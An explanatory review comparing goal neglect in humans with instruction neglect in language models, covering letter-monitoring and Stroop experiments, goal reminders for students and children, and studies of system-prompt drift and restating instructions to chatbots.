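# Reminders, restatement and task decomposition as remedies for neglect in humans and language models

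## What neglect is and where a remedy can act

Goal neglect is the failure to act on a rule that one has understood and can still state. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) introduced the term in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* to describe how some people in laboratory tests disregarded one requirement of a task even though they had understood and remembered it. To the person, it feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fail in a way that looks similar. A model can repeat an instruction word for word and still produce an answer that breaks it.

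People have tried similar remedies for neglect in humans and language models. They repeat the goal, give a cue when it is time to act, write the steps on a checklist, or split the task so that each part needs fewer rules. Even when the same remedy helps both, it takes separate evidence to show that they fail for the same reason, because one remedy can relieve several different limits. For example, a written list helps someone with a poor memory, but it also helps someone with a good memory who is often interrupted at work.

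### Neglect and the failures that resemble it

Suppose a volunteer at a food bank has to write the expiry date on every box, and some boxes go out without one. This is neglect if she remembers and understands the rule, has a pen and legible packets, and means to comply. If she no longer remembers the rule, she has forgotten it. If she thought it covered only tinned food, she misunderstood it. If the dates on the packets have worn off, she is unable to follow it, and if she skips it because she thinks it is a waste of time, she is unwilling.

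The difference matters because telling the volunteer the rule again would cure forgetting and would do nothing about the worn-off dates.

The simplest way to tell neglect from forgetting is to ask the person to state the rule (a recall probe). *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* notes that participants in studies of neglect can report the instructions both before and after the task. A person who cannot answer has forgotten the rule, and one who gives a garbled answer more likely misunderstood it. If the answer is correct, the experimenter still has to rule out inability, by having the person do the same thing in an easier setting, and unwillingness, by asking or by offering a reward. Asking about the rule during the task also reminds the person of it, so the timing of the question matters.

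Misunderstanding is easy to overlook in language models. In the n-back test, for example, a model must say whether the current letter matches the one a set number of places earlier. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hu and Lewis in which poor scores, which look like a sign of limited memory, could instead come from misreading the task.

### The letter-monitoring task

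Duncan and colleagues measured neglect with a letter-monitoring task that other researchers have since reused. In the version used in *Inattention and task switching performance*, each trial opens with the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT, which stay on the screen for one second. A second later, pairs of letters or digits flash on either side of a central dot. Each pair lasts 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. The participant reads aloud the letters on the instructed side and ignores the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds. For the last three pairs, plus means "read from the right" and minus means "read from the left". The whole sequence takes less than six seconds.

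A participant who shows neglect keeps reading as if the sign had not appeared, but can say afterwards what plus and minus mean. According to *Binet's Error*, people often break the rules even though experimenters strictly test that they understand and remember them. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* makes the stronger claim that participants can state the rule yet make no attempt to follow it.

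Duncan and colleagues named three conditions that bring on neglect: the task is new, errors produce little feedback, and several requirements apply at once. The letter task meets all three. Participants have not practised it before. A person who reads from the wrong side still finds letters there, so nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. The rules about sides, digits and signs all apply within the same few seconds.

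Under these conditions, neglect is closely associated with low scores on general intelligence, or g, the common factor that leads people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The best measures of g are tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. A typical test is the matrix puzzle, in which a person works out which pattern completes a grid. Duncan and colleagues also found that neglect was extremely common after frontal lobe damage, though some healthy volunteers showed it too.

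They propose that a set of requirements guides behaviour in any task, and that a process in the frontal lobes keeps those requirements active. Duncan later used the term "task model" for the working representation of rules that a person builds from the instructions. Its capacity is limited, so when instructions are complex, a rule can drop out or have too little influence on behaviour. Brain imaging is reasonably consistent with this account. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that the frontal and parietal regions active during fluid reasoning also become more active as a person receives new instructions. Damage to the same regions is associated with poorer fluid reasoning.

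A rival account attributes neglect to a failure of monitoring, in which the person holds the rule but misses the event that calls for it. Biondo (2017), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, compared the two accounts by measuring how errors cluster during a task. Both seem to be partly right. Neglect early in the task looked like a faulty task model, and later neglect looked more like a lapse in monitoring. Biondo also found that long practice combined with rare critical events led to more errors, many of them late. This complicates the link with novelty, since a person may neglect a rule because the task is unfamiliar or because it has become routine and the rule seldom applies.

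Clinicians describe a related pattern outside the laboratory, called the frontal lobe paradox. Some patients with frontal damage can explain a sensible plan and do well in an interview, then fail to carry out the plan at home. One well-known patient, EVR, was an accountant who had surgery on both frontal lobes. He kept an IQ above 130 and scored well on tests of planning and control, but he could no longer do his job, and simple tasks took him hours. The tests may partly explain the paradox. Duncan pointed out that IQ tests measure acquired knowledge as well as fluid intelligence, so a patient can lose much of their fluid intelligence and still score well.

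The direct evidence for the paradox is limited and old. For a 2022 review, reviewers screened 20,537 search results and kept 28 documents. Of these, 22 were academic texts, half of them more than 30 years old. Only three were empirical studies. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and five were position papers, which tended to cite earlier position papers as evidence. One person did most of the screening, so the reviewers may have missed some work, but they are unlikely to have missed a large modern literature. The evidence for neglect is stronger because neglect appears during the test, where an experimenter sets the rules and can ask about them.

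### How a language model receives its instructions

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context window is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. This includes the user's question, the answer so far, earlier exchanges and any documents. Many models also accept images, which an encoder converts into numbers that the model can process alongside the text.

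The company or person who deploys the model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the context window. The user and the model then take turns writing messages, and each message adds text to the window.

An instruction in the context window stays there word for word unless software removes it, and a model can answer a recall probe by copying it. We therefore learn less when a model passes the probe than when a person does. A pass shows that the instruction is present and that the model can find it, but not whether the instruction influenced the earlier answer.

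The mechanism that links an instruction to the next word is attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score *s* and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the model blends information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A rule therefore shares a fixed total with everything else in the window. If one token of the rule has a score of 5 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0, the rule's token gets about 60% of the weight. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets about 13%. This illustration shows how a rule can be present and have little effect. But real models make many such calculations in each of many layers, and training can raise the score of an important instruction, so a longer text doesn't necessarily weaken a rule.

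Developers also run models as agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the tools, manages the context window and can insert its own messages. When the window fills up, the scaffold may replace older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule and the model then breaks it, the failure is forgetting. But if a coding agent stops running tests while the rule requiring them is still in the window, the failure may well be neglect.

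### The Stroop test on language models

In the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, a person sees a colour word in ink of another colour, such as RED in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes, making people slower and less accurate. The task suits language models because they too have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) tested two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. The preprint came out in March 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the paper in June 2026.

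The researchers showed each model an image with a list of one to 40 items and asked it to read the words or name their colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X. Each string was as long as the corresponding colour word, according to heise's *Stroop effect*.

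With conflicting ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds the figure for 20 words, which was 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up for longer, with 76% at 20 words, and then fell to 24% at 40. People stay at around 95% even in sessions of up to an hour. In the mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the conflicting words dropped almost to zero. (Dolan gives 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude in lists of 40 conflicting words, but those numbers probably belong to the mixed lists.)

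Accuracy on the X strings was nearly perfect. So was accuracy on word reading, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. The models could evidently make out the colours and work through a long list, but they failed when they had to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain these failures, because the models followed the same kind of instruction well on short lists. Forgetting is also an odd description, because the instruction stayed in the context window. In a further example from January 2025 in PNAS Nexus, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten conflicting words with no instruction. The model identified the Stroop test and listed each word's colour, but got only seven of the ten right. This is weaker evidence of neglect than a recall probe after a failed trial would be, because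 nobody had given the model a rule to follow.

Inability is harder to rule out. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked inside CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and found that it represents a word's identity more strongly than its ink colour. When they scrambled the letters to remove the word's meaning, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink, compared with roughly 20% for real colour words in conflicting ink. Some of the trouble may therefore arise when the image is encoded, before the instruction can have any effect. On that reading, the X strings are an imperfect control, because they show only that a model can see a colour when no word competes with it.

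In the same study, Teker and colleagues also found contrary evidence when they gave single conflicting words to Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, and varied the instruction. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% depending on the wording. Since one wording yields 97%, the colour must be reaching the part of the model that produces the answer.

A text-only version of the test supports the same conclusion. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open models a written Stroop task in which a label stated the colour. The models' average accuracy fell from 93% when word and label agreed to 56% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The models answered with the forbidden word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In all 23 model families, the conflict reduced accuracy more than it did in people.

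Patel and colleagues argue that attention in language models is fundamentally limited in resolving conflicts over long contexts, because an instruction can make reading less likely but cannot block it. Their tests of newer models give this some support. According to TechRadar, in September 2025 they put three newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5) through a smaller set of trials and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could do the task perfectly, but did so by writing and running code. Patel told Dolan that this avoids the test, much as a person might blur their vision to keep from reading the word. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure control, but it matters less to someone who wants the right colours. Blurring one's vision is a good example of a remedy because it removes the competing word.

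The word "fundamentally" overstates the evidence. Patel said in the same interview that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though he thought this would be a task-specific skill. The models in the study are also several generations old, and how badly a model does depends heavily on the form of the test. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, made no errors on a Stroop task used as a control, but *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) reports that models with good scores on ordinary colour tests still fail when the question itself is part of the image.

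The same is true of the flanker task, in which the answer depends on a central symbol whose neighbours may conflict with it. Models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) got 40% to 60% of the conflicting strings right, while people usually get 93% to 96%. Hou and colleagues found a much smaller difference between models and people on their own version of the task, which could be due to chance.

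### When a model cannot do what it explains

Some failures that look like neglect have a different cause. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Both said 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, both correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left.

Zhang argues that the models learned to describe the procedure and to produce answers as two separate patterns in text, with nothing that makes the description govern the answer. Zhang also argues that the networks can only approximate exact arithmetic. If so, the models lacked a reliable way to carry out the operation, rather than ignoring a rule they could have followed. A calculator would give them a reliable way to do it, but a reminder to compare decimals correctly would not.

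The line between inability and neglect is less sharp here than Zhang suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the comparison when it answered straight away, but when it wrote out the steps to explain the method, using the same numbers, it correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. Zhang's analysis covers models without tools or explicit reasoning steps, and Zhang cites a mathematical proof that intermediate steps widen the range of problems such a network can solve. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer.

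Patel and colleagues tested whether the model could perform the act when nothing competed with it, which is a useful check for studying remedies. GPT-4o could name the colour of a row of Xs. In Zhang's test, the direct answer was wrong even though the question contained only two numbers.

### Four places where a remedy can act

A remedy can act on the strength of the rule, the moment that triggers it, where it is stored, or how much competes with it.

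A neglected rule seems to be present but too weak. Duncan and colleagues describe neglect in people as a requirement that is not active enough, and Patel and colleagues describe the instruction to a model as a soft constraint. Repeating the rule or stating it more forcefully can backfire, even though it is the obvious response. When Teker and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to ignore the written word and name only the ink, it got 31% right, compared with 60% for a shorter question that did not mention the word. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model towards it.

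A rule can also be strong enough but come to mind too late. In the letter task, the plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second, and a participant who misses its meaning keeps reading from the wrong side. Biondo linked neglect to this failure to recognise what a cue means. An if-then plan, which ties an action to a specific situation, is a remedy for this problem of timing. So is a tone that prompts people to review their goals without specifying them.

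Storage is a different problem for people and for models. A person holds the rule in memory, and a checklist moves it onto paper. A model already has the rule in writing, but the rule's position can change, for instance from the start of a long context window to the end, or into a file that the scaffold reinserts at intervals.

The X strings removed competition, and a shorter list also reduces it. Decomposition, or splitting a task into parts, relies on the same idea by giving each part only the rules and material it needs.

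Most remedies act at more than one of these places, so it is hard to tell from a remedy's success what caused the failure. Suppose someone split a list of 40 colour words into eight lists of five and GPT-4o's accuracy went back up to 91%. Each list would contain fewer competing words, but the model would also receive the instruction eight times, each time just before using it. To find out which change had helped, an experimenter would have to repeat the instruction every five words in the unsplit list.

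## Restating the goal to people

Psychologists have had people stop every 12 or 24 words during a long Stroop test to say the instruction aloud. Someone who can already state the instruction learns nothing from repeating it, so it isn't obvious that this should help. If it does, repetition must either make the instruction more active in the person's mind at that moment or change something else, such as how often they pause.

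### Why a known rule may need repeating

Most of this research builds on an explanation by Kane and Engle (2003). As Hood and Hutchison (2021) describe it in *Providing goal reminders eliminates the relationship between working memory capacity and Stroop*, how well people keep to the goal depends largely on how often the task itself reminds them of it. In some of Kane and Engle's Stroop lists, 75% or 80% of the words matched their ink. Reading the word usually gives the right answer in such a list, so a person can slip into reading without noticing anything wrong. Then BLUE appears in red ink and they say "blue". This happens less in a list of mostly conflicting words, because each conflict reminds the person to name the colour.

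Kane and Engle found that this mattered most for people with low working memory capacity, who can keep less available while doing something else. In the mostly matching lists, they made more errors on conflicting words than people with high capacity. In the mostly conflicting lists, the gap was smaller and did not always appear. In *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity*, Morey, Elliott and colleagues (2012) also concluded that capacity is linked to Stroop interference mainly through how readily people keep a goal active.

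On this account, people make errors when they lose track of the goal and read the word instead of naming its colour. Even when they keep the goal in mind, they still have to resolve the conflict between word and colour, which slows their correct answers. Restating the goal should therefore reduce errors more than it speeds people up.

Comparing different lists is a weak test of this idea because the lists differ in other ways. A word that usually appears in its own colour may trigger reading whatever the person's goal. People may also settle into a fast rhythm on matching words, which a conflicting word disrupts. Later studies found evidence that neither is a complete explanation, but a cleaner test is to keep the list the same and remind only some people of the goal.

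Matching words might also do harm by strengthening the habit, because the rule and the habit give the same answer when the ink and the word agree. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, looked for a similar effect between two rules. They read short lists of digits or letters to 101 healthy adults, who repeated each list in an order that changed between tasks, for example digits forwards in one task and backwards in the next. A few lists, such as 2-8-8-2, had the same answer under both rules. People made more errors on the list that followed one of these, but only when the lists had four items rather than two.

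Very few of the errors were answers that the old rule would have produced, so people had not simply gone back to using it. Roca and colleagues suggest that reviving the old rule disturbed the use of the current one more generally. Another possibility is that 2-8-8-2 is an easy list and people relax after an easy item. The result is also harder to interpret because, in one of the three tasks, the extra ordering errors came a list later than the researchers had predicted.

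An earlier goal can completely replace the current one, but this seems to be rare. Roca and colleagues reviewed the records of 52 people who had spent a minute listing words beginning with P and then a minute listing animals. Four of them, after naming an animal beginning with P, went back to listing P words that were not animals. Three had frontotemporal dementia and the fourth was a healthy volunteer. The researchers didn't test a remedy, but their results suggest that a reminder may have to counteract an earlier goal that the current task keeps bringing to mind.

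### The first experiment at Montana State

Hood and Hutchison tested 210 students at Montana State University. They measured each student's working memory capacity with a span test, in which the student memorises letters while checking simple sums. The students then named the ink colour of 216 words, three-quarters of which were printed in the colour they named.

One group stopped every 12 words to say that they should name the colour and not the word. A second group stopped just as often to say an irrelevant sentence about their psychology course. A third group had a rest every 60 words and said nothing.

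The irrelevant sentence matters because restating the goal also interrupts the task. Meier and Kane (2013) found that low working memory capacity hurts Stroop performance most after a long run of matching words. Any pause breaks up such a run, so pausing might help regardless of what the person says.

In the group that only rested, students with lower capacity showed larger Stroop effects in their errors, with a correlation of −.33. In the group that stated the goal, the correlation was .07, which is indistinguishable from zero and reliably different from the resting group's. In the group that said the irrelevant sentence, the correlation was −.17, which did not differ reliably from either of the other groups'. *Once established, goal reminders provide long-lasting and cumulative benefits* (Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison, 2022) reports a direct comparison between the goal and the irrelevant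 sentence, which found no difference. So we can't tell from the 2021 experiment how much of the benefit came from the words and how much from stopping to speak.

Stating the goal also did not reduce errors overall. The paper's title is accurate, since the relationship between capacity and errors disappeared, but that doesn't mean everyone did better. If the students with low capacity improved and the average stayed the same, those with high capacity must have done slightly worse, unless the differences were partly due to chance.

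The researchers found another weakness in the design when they went back to the data. Although three-quarters of all the words matched, the share that matched among the 12 words after a statement ranged from 33% to 100%. A conflicting word is itself a reminder, so some students got many extra reminders just after the spoken one.

### One sentence or two

Hood and colleagues corrected this by fixing the share at three-quarters in every set of 12 words. They also lengthened the task to 384 words and had people say a sentence aloud every 24 words, to give them more time to lose track of the goal. The goal sentence appeared on the screen without "color" and "word", which people had to supply from memory. The irrelevant sentence also had gaps, so both sentences involved a similar pause, some speech and a little recall.

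In Experiment 1, 104 students said the goal and an irrelevant sentence eight times each, in a mixed order. The link between capacity and errors remained strong after the irrelevant sentence and was nearly as strong after the goal, and the difference was not reliable (p = .064). The experiment was large enough to have a better than 95% chance of detecting the expected drop in the correlation from −.30 to zero.

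In Experiment 2, each of 199 students said only one of the sentences throughout. This time the correlation was −.40 with the irrelevant sentence and −.05 with the goal. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in errors that goes with differences in capacity, and it makes the contrast easier to see:

| Experiment | What people did | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
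| 2021 | Rested every 60 words | −.33 | 11% |
| 2021 | Said the irrelevant sentence every 12 words | −.17 | 3% |
| 2021 | Stated the goal every 12 words | .07 | 0.4% |
| 2022, Experiment 1 | After the irrelevant sentence | −.42 | 17% |
| 2022, Experiment 1 | After stating the goal | −.30 | 9% |
| 2022, Experiment 2 | Said only the irrelevant sentence, every 24 words | −.40 | 16% |
| 2022, Experiment 2 | Stated only the goal, every 24 words | −.05 | 0.2% |

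Capacity accounted for about a sixth of the variation in errors among students who said the irrelevant sentence, and for almost none among those who stated the goal.

The evidence for this contrast is good but not overwhelming. The researchers calculate that an experiment of this size has a 70% chance of detecting a difference between correlations as large as the one they found, using the usual two-sided test. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. The paper's main analysis gives odds of more than 10²¹ to one in favour of an effect, but it treats hundreds of answers from one student as more independent than they are, because it lets students differ in their overall error rate but not in how much conflict affected them. A simple test comparing the two correlations, given the group sizes, yields a p-value of about .01.

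Hood and colleagues think the goal sentence failed in Experiment 1 because mixing it with the irrelevant sentence led students to stop paying attention to both. If the goal had instead stayed active while students said the irrelevant sentence, the link with capacity would have weakened in both conditions, but it stayed strong in both.

The researchers checked for carry-over by looking only at the first 24 words, before participants had seen a second sentence. They found no reliable benefit there, but Experiment 2 had shown none in its first 24 words either, so this check could not have established whether carry-over occurred. They suggest giving people four or five goal reminders in a row and then adding irrelevant sentences, to see whether people still follow a well-established goal. Until someone runs that experiment, the explanation is plausible but untested, and this version of the task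 has produced one success and one failure.

### How long the benefit lasted and who gained

In Experiment 2 the benefit lasted at least until the next reminder, 24 words later. Among students with low capacity, errors increased over the 24 words for those who said the irrelevant sentence but stayed level for those who stated the goal. The difference between the groups was therefore smallest in the first six words after a statement. The paper calls the benefit long-lasting, although 24 words probably take only a minute or so.

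The earlier experiment had suggested the reverse. Hood and Hutchison found a reliable benefit in the first six words after the goal statement but not in the next six. The two halves did not differ reliably, though, so this result is weak evidence that the reminder wore off.

The benefit also built up with repetition, becoming reliable only after the second reminder. Students in the lowest third for capacity then kept improving until about the fourth or fifth, when they made nearly as few errors as students in the top third, and they stayed at that level. This gradual improvement suggests that people learn the goal better each time they state it. If each reminder had only revived the goal for a short time, the first should have worked about as well as the fifth.

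Almost all the errors were on conflicting words, and students with low capacity improved most. Those with high capacity had less room to improve, which alone would weaken the link between capacity and errors. Stating the goal also reduced the delay that conflicting words caused, but there was no good evidence that it did so more for students with low capacity. This roughly fits Kane and Engle's distinction, since losing the goal should show up in errors.

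These results support the idea that the students knew the rule but neglected it. Each reminder also tested whether they remembered the rule, because they had to complete the goal sentence, and everyone did so correctly. The researchers excluded one student who read out the word on every trial, which looks more like misunderstanding or unwillingness than neglect.

Experiment 2 separates the effect of the reminder's content from the effect of the pause better than the 2021 study did, because both groups stopped and spoke equally often. But it had no silent group, so the irrelevant sentence might have hurt performance rather than the goal sentence helping it. Hood and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Students with low capacity improved over the first few goal reminders. Studies without reminders also normally find a link between capacity and errors in mostly matching lists. And in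 the 2021 study, students who said the irrelevant sentence did no worse than those who only rested.

Students who said the goal 16 times, with an experimenter beside them recording every answer, also had reason to think the experimenter cared about it. This second difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, and some students may have tried harder because of it. A control sentence such as "I should do my best on this task" would show whether encouragement has the same effect as the rule itself.

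### Goal reminders for children

Young children show neglect clearly. In a box-search game, a square on the lid of a box means there is a sticker inside, and a triangle means the box is empty. Three-year-olds often answer questions about these rules correctly and then open the boxes with triangles anyway.

Earlier studies had found that children make fewer such errors when an adult makes them wait before they reach. One explanation was that the urge to open the box fades with time. Barker and Munakata (2015), in *Time Isn’t of the Essence*, noticed that the adults in these studies had usually given extra reminders along with the delay. They tested the two separately on 150 three-year-olds, with 30 children in each condition. The delay was about two and a half seconds. The figures below show how often children correctly left a triangle box shut:

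| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 63% | 68% |
| Reminder | 81% | 83% |

A fifth group had a reminder, a delay and a screen that briefly hid the box, and scored 80%. Reminders made a reliable difference, but delays did not. Children who had reminders also reached for the sticker boxes faster, so the reminders did not work by making them slow or cautious. Children who chose to go slowly made fewer errors, but making other children wait did not help them in the same way. Barker and Munakata conclude that children can use time to think, but will not necessarily do so when they are given it.

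This study separates the effect of a reminder from that of a pause more clearly than any of the others, but its reminder was more than a restatement. Children got an extra instruction before the game, to wait for the right shape before opening a box, and a cue that drew their attention to the shape on every trial. In the version without a delay, the experimenter gave this cue by tapping the shape with a finger. Barker and Munakata suspect that the tap mattered more than the instruction, because three-year-olds seldom prepare in advance and the instruction came before the test began. If so, much of the benefit came from a cue that didn't restate the rule.

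Delays may still help on other tasks. In the day-night task, children have to say "day" when they see the moon and "night" when they see the sun. Ling and colleagues (2016) found that children did better when they had to wait for an experimenter to finish a song. In an earlier version, the song told them to think about the answer, so it was a reminder as well as a delay.

Reminders that add no pause to a task seem to work for children much as they do for adults. Marcovitch, Boseovski and Knapp (2007) used a card game in which children sort by one feature, such as colour, and then have to switch to another. According to the summary by Fitamen, Blaye and Camos (2019) in *Five-Year-Old Children's Working Memory Can Be Improved*, children neglected the new rule more when most of the cards belonged in the same pile under both rules. Such cards give a child no reason to think about which rule applies.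 Conflicting cards added no pause, so an interruption can't explain their benefit. But a child who sees many of them also gets more practice with the new rule, so the benefit may not come from being reminded.

Chevalier and Blaye (2009) showed five- and six-year-olds a picture at the start of each card to indicate which sorting rule applied. For some children a multicoloured ribbon meant "sort by colour", and for others a grey square did. The children sorted faster and more accurately with the ribbon. Both pictures appeared at the same moment, so a pause before sorting can't explain the difference. The ribbon may have done more to keep the goal active, or it may just have been easier to understand, since a child has to remember what a grey square stands for.

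Fitamen and colleagues tried a similar cue in a memory task. Children aged four and five saw a series of drawings and had to name them after a few seconds. During the wait, an object moved across the screen to the place where recall would begin. Some children saw an abstract shape, and others saw a school bag that carried the pictures. Some followed the object with their eyes and others with a finger.

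Five-year-olds remembered more with the bag than with the abstract shape, but only if they followed it with a finger. Four-year-olds did not benefit, perhaps because tracking the bag and understanding the extra instructions took too much of their attention. The delay was the same with either shape, so it can't explain the advantage of the bag. But the bag turned the task into a small story about delivering pictures, and a more interesting task could improve memory without restoring a neglected goal. The children also had to remember items rather than follow a rule, so this is only indirect evidence about neglect.

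### Saying the goal to oneself

People can also restate a goal silently, and many seem to do so. According to Fitamen and colleagues, research on switching between tasks suggests that adults and children hold the current goal in mind as words. In Chevalier and Blaye's card game, a spoken cue worked even better than the ribbon, presumably because the child didn't have to put it into words.

Researchers can test whether inner speech keeps a goal active by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud as they work, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. If inner speech does keep the goal active, neglect should increase. But errors might also increase only because people find it hard to do two things at once, so the fair comparison is with a task that is about as distracting but leaves speech free, such as tapping a foot to a steady beat.

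The irrelevant sentence used at Montana State has the same problem. Students can't silently rehearse the goal while saying a sentence about a psychology course, so this control might itself remove a reminder. The effect is probably small, because saying the sentence takes only a few seconds per 24 words, and the students who said it in 2021 did no worse than those who rested.

Putting a goal into words can hurt performance when the task itself uses words. In an earlier experiment by Fitamen and colleagues, young children had to remember a list of named pictures. A spoken reminder of the goal made their recall worse, while a picture reminder made no difference. The researchers think the spoken reminder interfered with the names the children were trying to remember. The goal sentence used at Montana State might have interfered in a similar way, because it mentions the word that people are supposed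 to ignore. It still helped them, whereas mentioning the word seemed to hurt the model Qwen2-VL. The student experiments didn't test a shorter sentence that mentioned only the colour, which might have worked even better.

If people keep the goal active themselves, giving them something else to remember should also increase neglect. Hood and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. Kalanthroff and colleagues (2015) found more Stroop interference when people had to keep track of a series of letters at the same time. Entel and Tzelgov (2019) found that practising on conflicting words reduced later interference in a mostly matching list, as an effortless reminder should, but that a heavy memory load removed the benefit. Moss, Kikumoto and Mayr (2020), however, found little or no effect of load in four experiments. Participants saw a single Stroop word while holding up to five items in memory,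 then answered a question about the items. Hood and colleagues point out that participants never saw a run of matching words, so they had little opportunity to lose track of the goal.

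## Restating instructions to language models

The students at Montana State seemed to learn the goal better each time they said it. A language model can't learn an instruction this way during a conversation, because its training is over and the instruction is already in its context window word for word. A second copy can still change how the model computes the next token. It gives the instruction a larger share of attention, puts it closer to the answer, and follows text that came after the first copy.

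### What a second copy changes

Suppose an instruction is 50 tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. (In the attention formula this means a score about 3 points higher, because exp(3) is about 20.) One copy then weighs as much as 1,000 ordinary tokens. If the window holds *c* copies and *N* other tokens, the instruction's share of attention is

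share = 1,000*c* / (1,000*c* + *N*)

| Other tokens | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In the long conversation, the second copy almost doubles the share but leaves it tiny. Restoring it to 50% would take 100 copies, or 5,000 tokens of instructions. Training that raised the score from 3 to 7.6 would also restore it to 50%, with a single copy.

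This formula doesn't include distance, but real models also encode each token's position. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between a problem's facts and its question, then blocked the model from attending to them. Blocked tokens have no weight, so the formula predicts no change. Yet Llama 3's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%, even though only the distance between the facts and the question had changed.

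The order of the text matters because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If a prompt says "mention any allergens" and then gives a recipe, the model can use the rule when processing the recipe, but it has already processed the rule without the recipe. Repeating the rule after the recipe lets the model use the ingredients when it processes the second copy.

The formula also assumes that each copy has the same effect as the last. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, began prompts with up to 30 copies of a word and measured how likely 13 open models were to use that word in the next clause. The probability rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% after three copies and fell to 6.5% after 30. In the text-generating models whose attention Wang examined, adding copies reduced the attention each one received but increased their total share. A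 larger share of attention therefore doesn't guarantee more influence, at least for single words, but Wang didn't test whether this also holds for instructions.

### Rules that fade during a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made some of the early measurements of how chatbots follow their instructions less well as a conversation continues. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a short program to check the answers. Two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts then talked to each other for eight rounds. To test one round, the researchers replaced the message the chatbot had received with a fixed question and scored its new answer.

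In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The test measured whether the model followed a stated rule, not its general accuracy, and the rule was still in the context window when the model broke it.

In a smaller Llama 2 model, the researchers tracked how much of one attention head's weight went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply between turns. The toy formula instead predicts a smooth decline with every new token, whoever wrote it.

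They then compared repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages with split-softmax, a method that adds no text. Split-softmax raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and reduces the other shares to match. With a power of 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. When both methods lowered scores on a general knowledge test by the same amount, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repetition did. It worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. Because split-softmax leaves the instruction where it is, its success suggests that the share of attention matters in its own right. But this comparison used only five system prompts on one model, and the researchers didn't insert irrelevant text of the same length as a control.

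A more recent test found a large benefit from restating. *DIAL* (2026) introduces a way of steering a model from the inside and compares it with ordinary prompting. The model answered ten requests in one conversation while following an instruction to bring in a particular concept. At the tenth turn, prompting scored 0.25 overall when only the first message contained the instruction and 1.34 when every message did. Adding the internal steering raised the score to 1.47, so restating alone had left room for improvement. With restating, the model had ten copies of the instruction by the tenth turn, one right beside the answer, so the result can't separate the effect of the number of copies from that of their position. This comparison had no filler of equal length either.

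Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether this kind of drift keeps growing. They compared a model's predictions for the next token with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. Their measure, called KL divergence, is zero when the predictions match. They describe how the divergence *D* changes from one turn to the next as

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the model's own tendency to drift or recover, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. Suppose a model gains 4 units of drift each turn and loses half of what it already has. Its drift will settle at 8, where the gain and the loss are equal. A reminder that removes one more unit every turn lowers that level to 6. A single reminder lowers drift only temporarily, and it then rises back towards 8.

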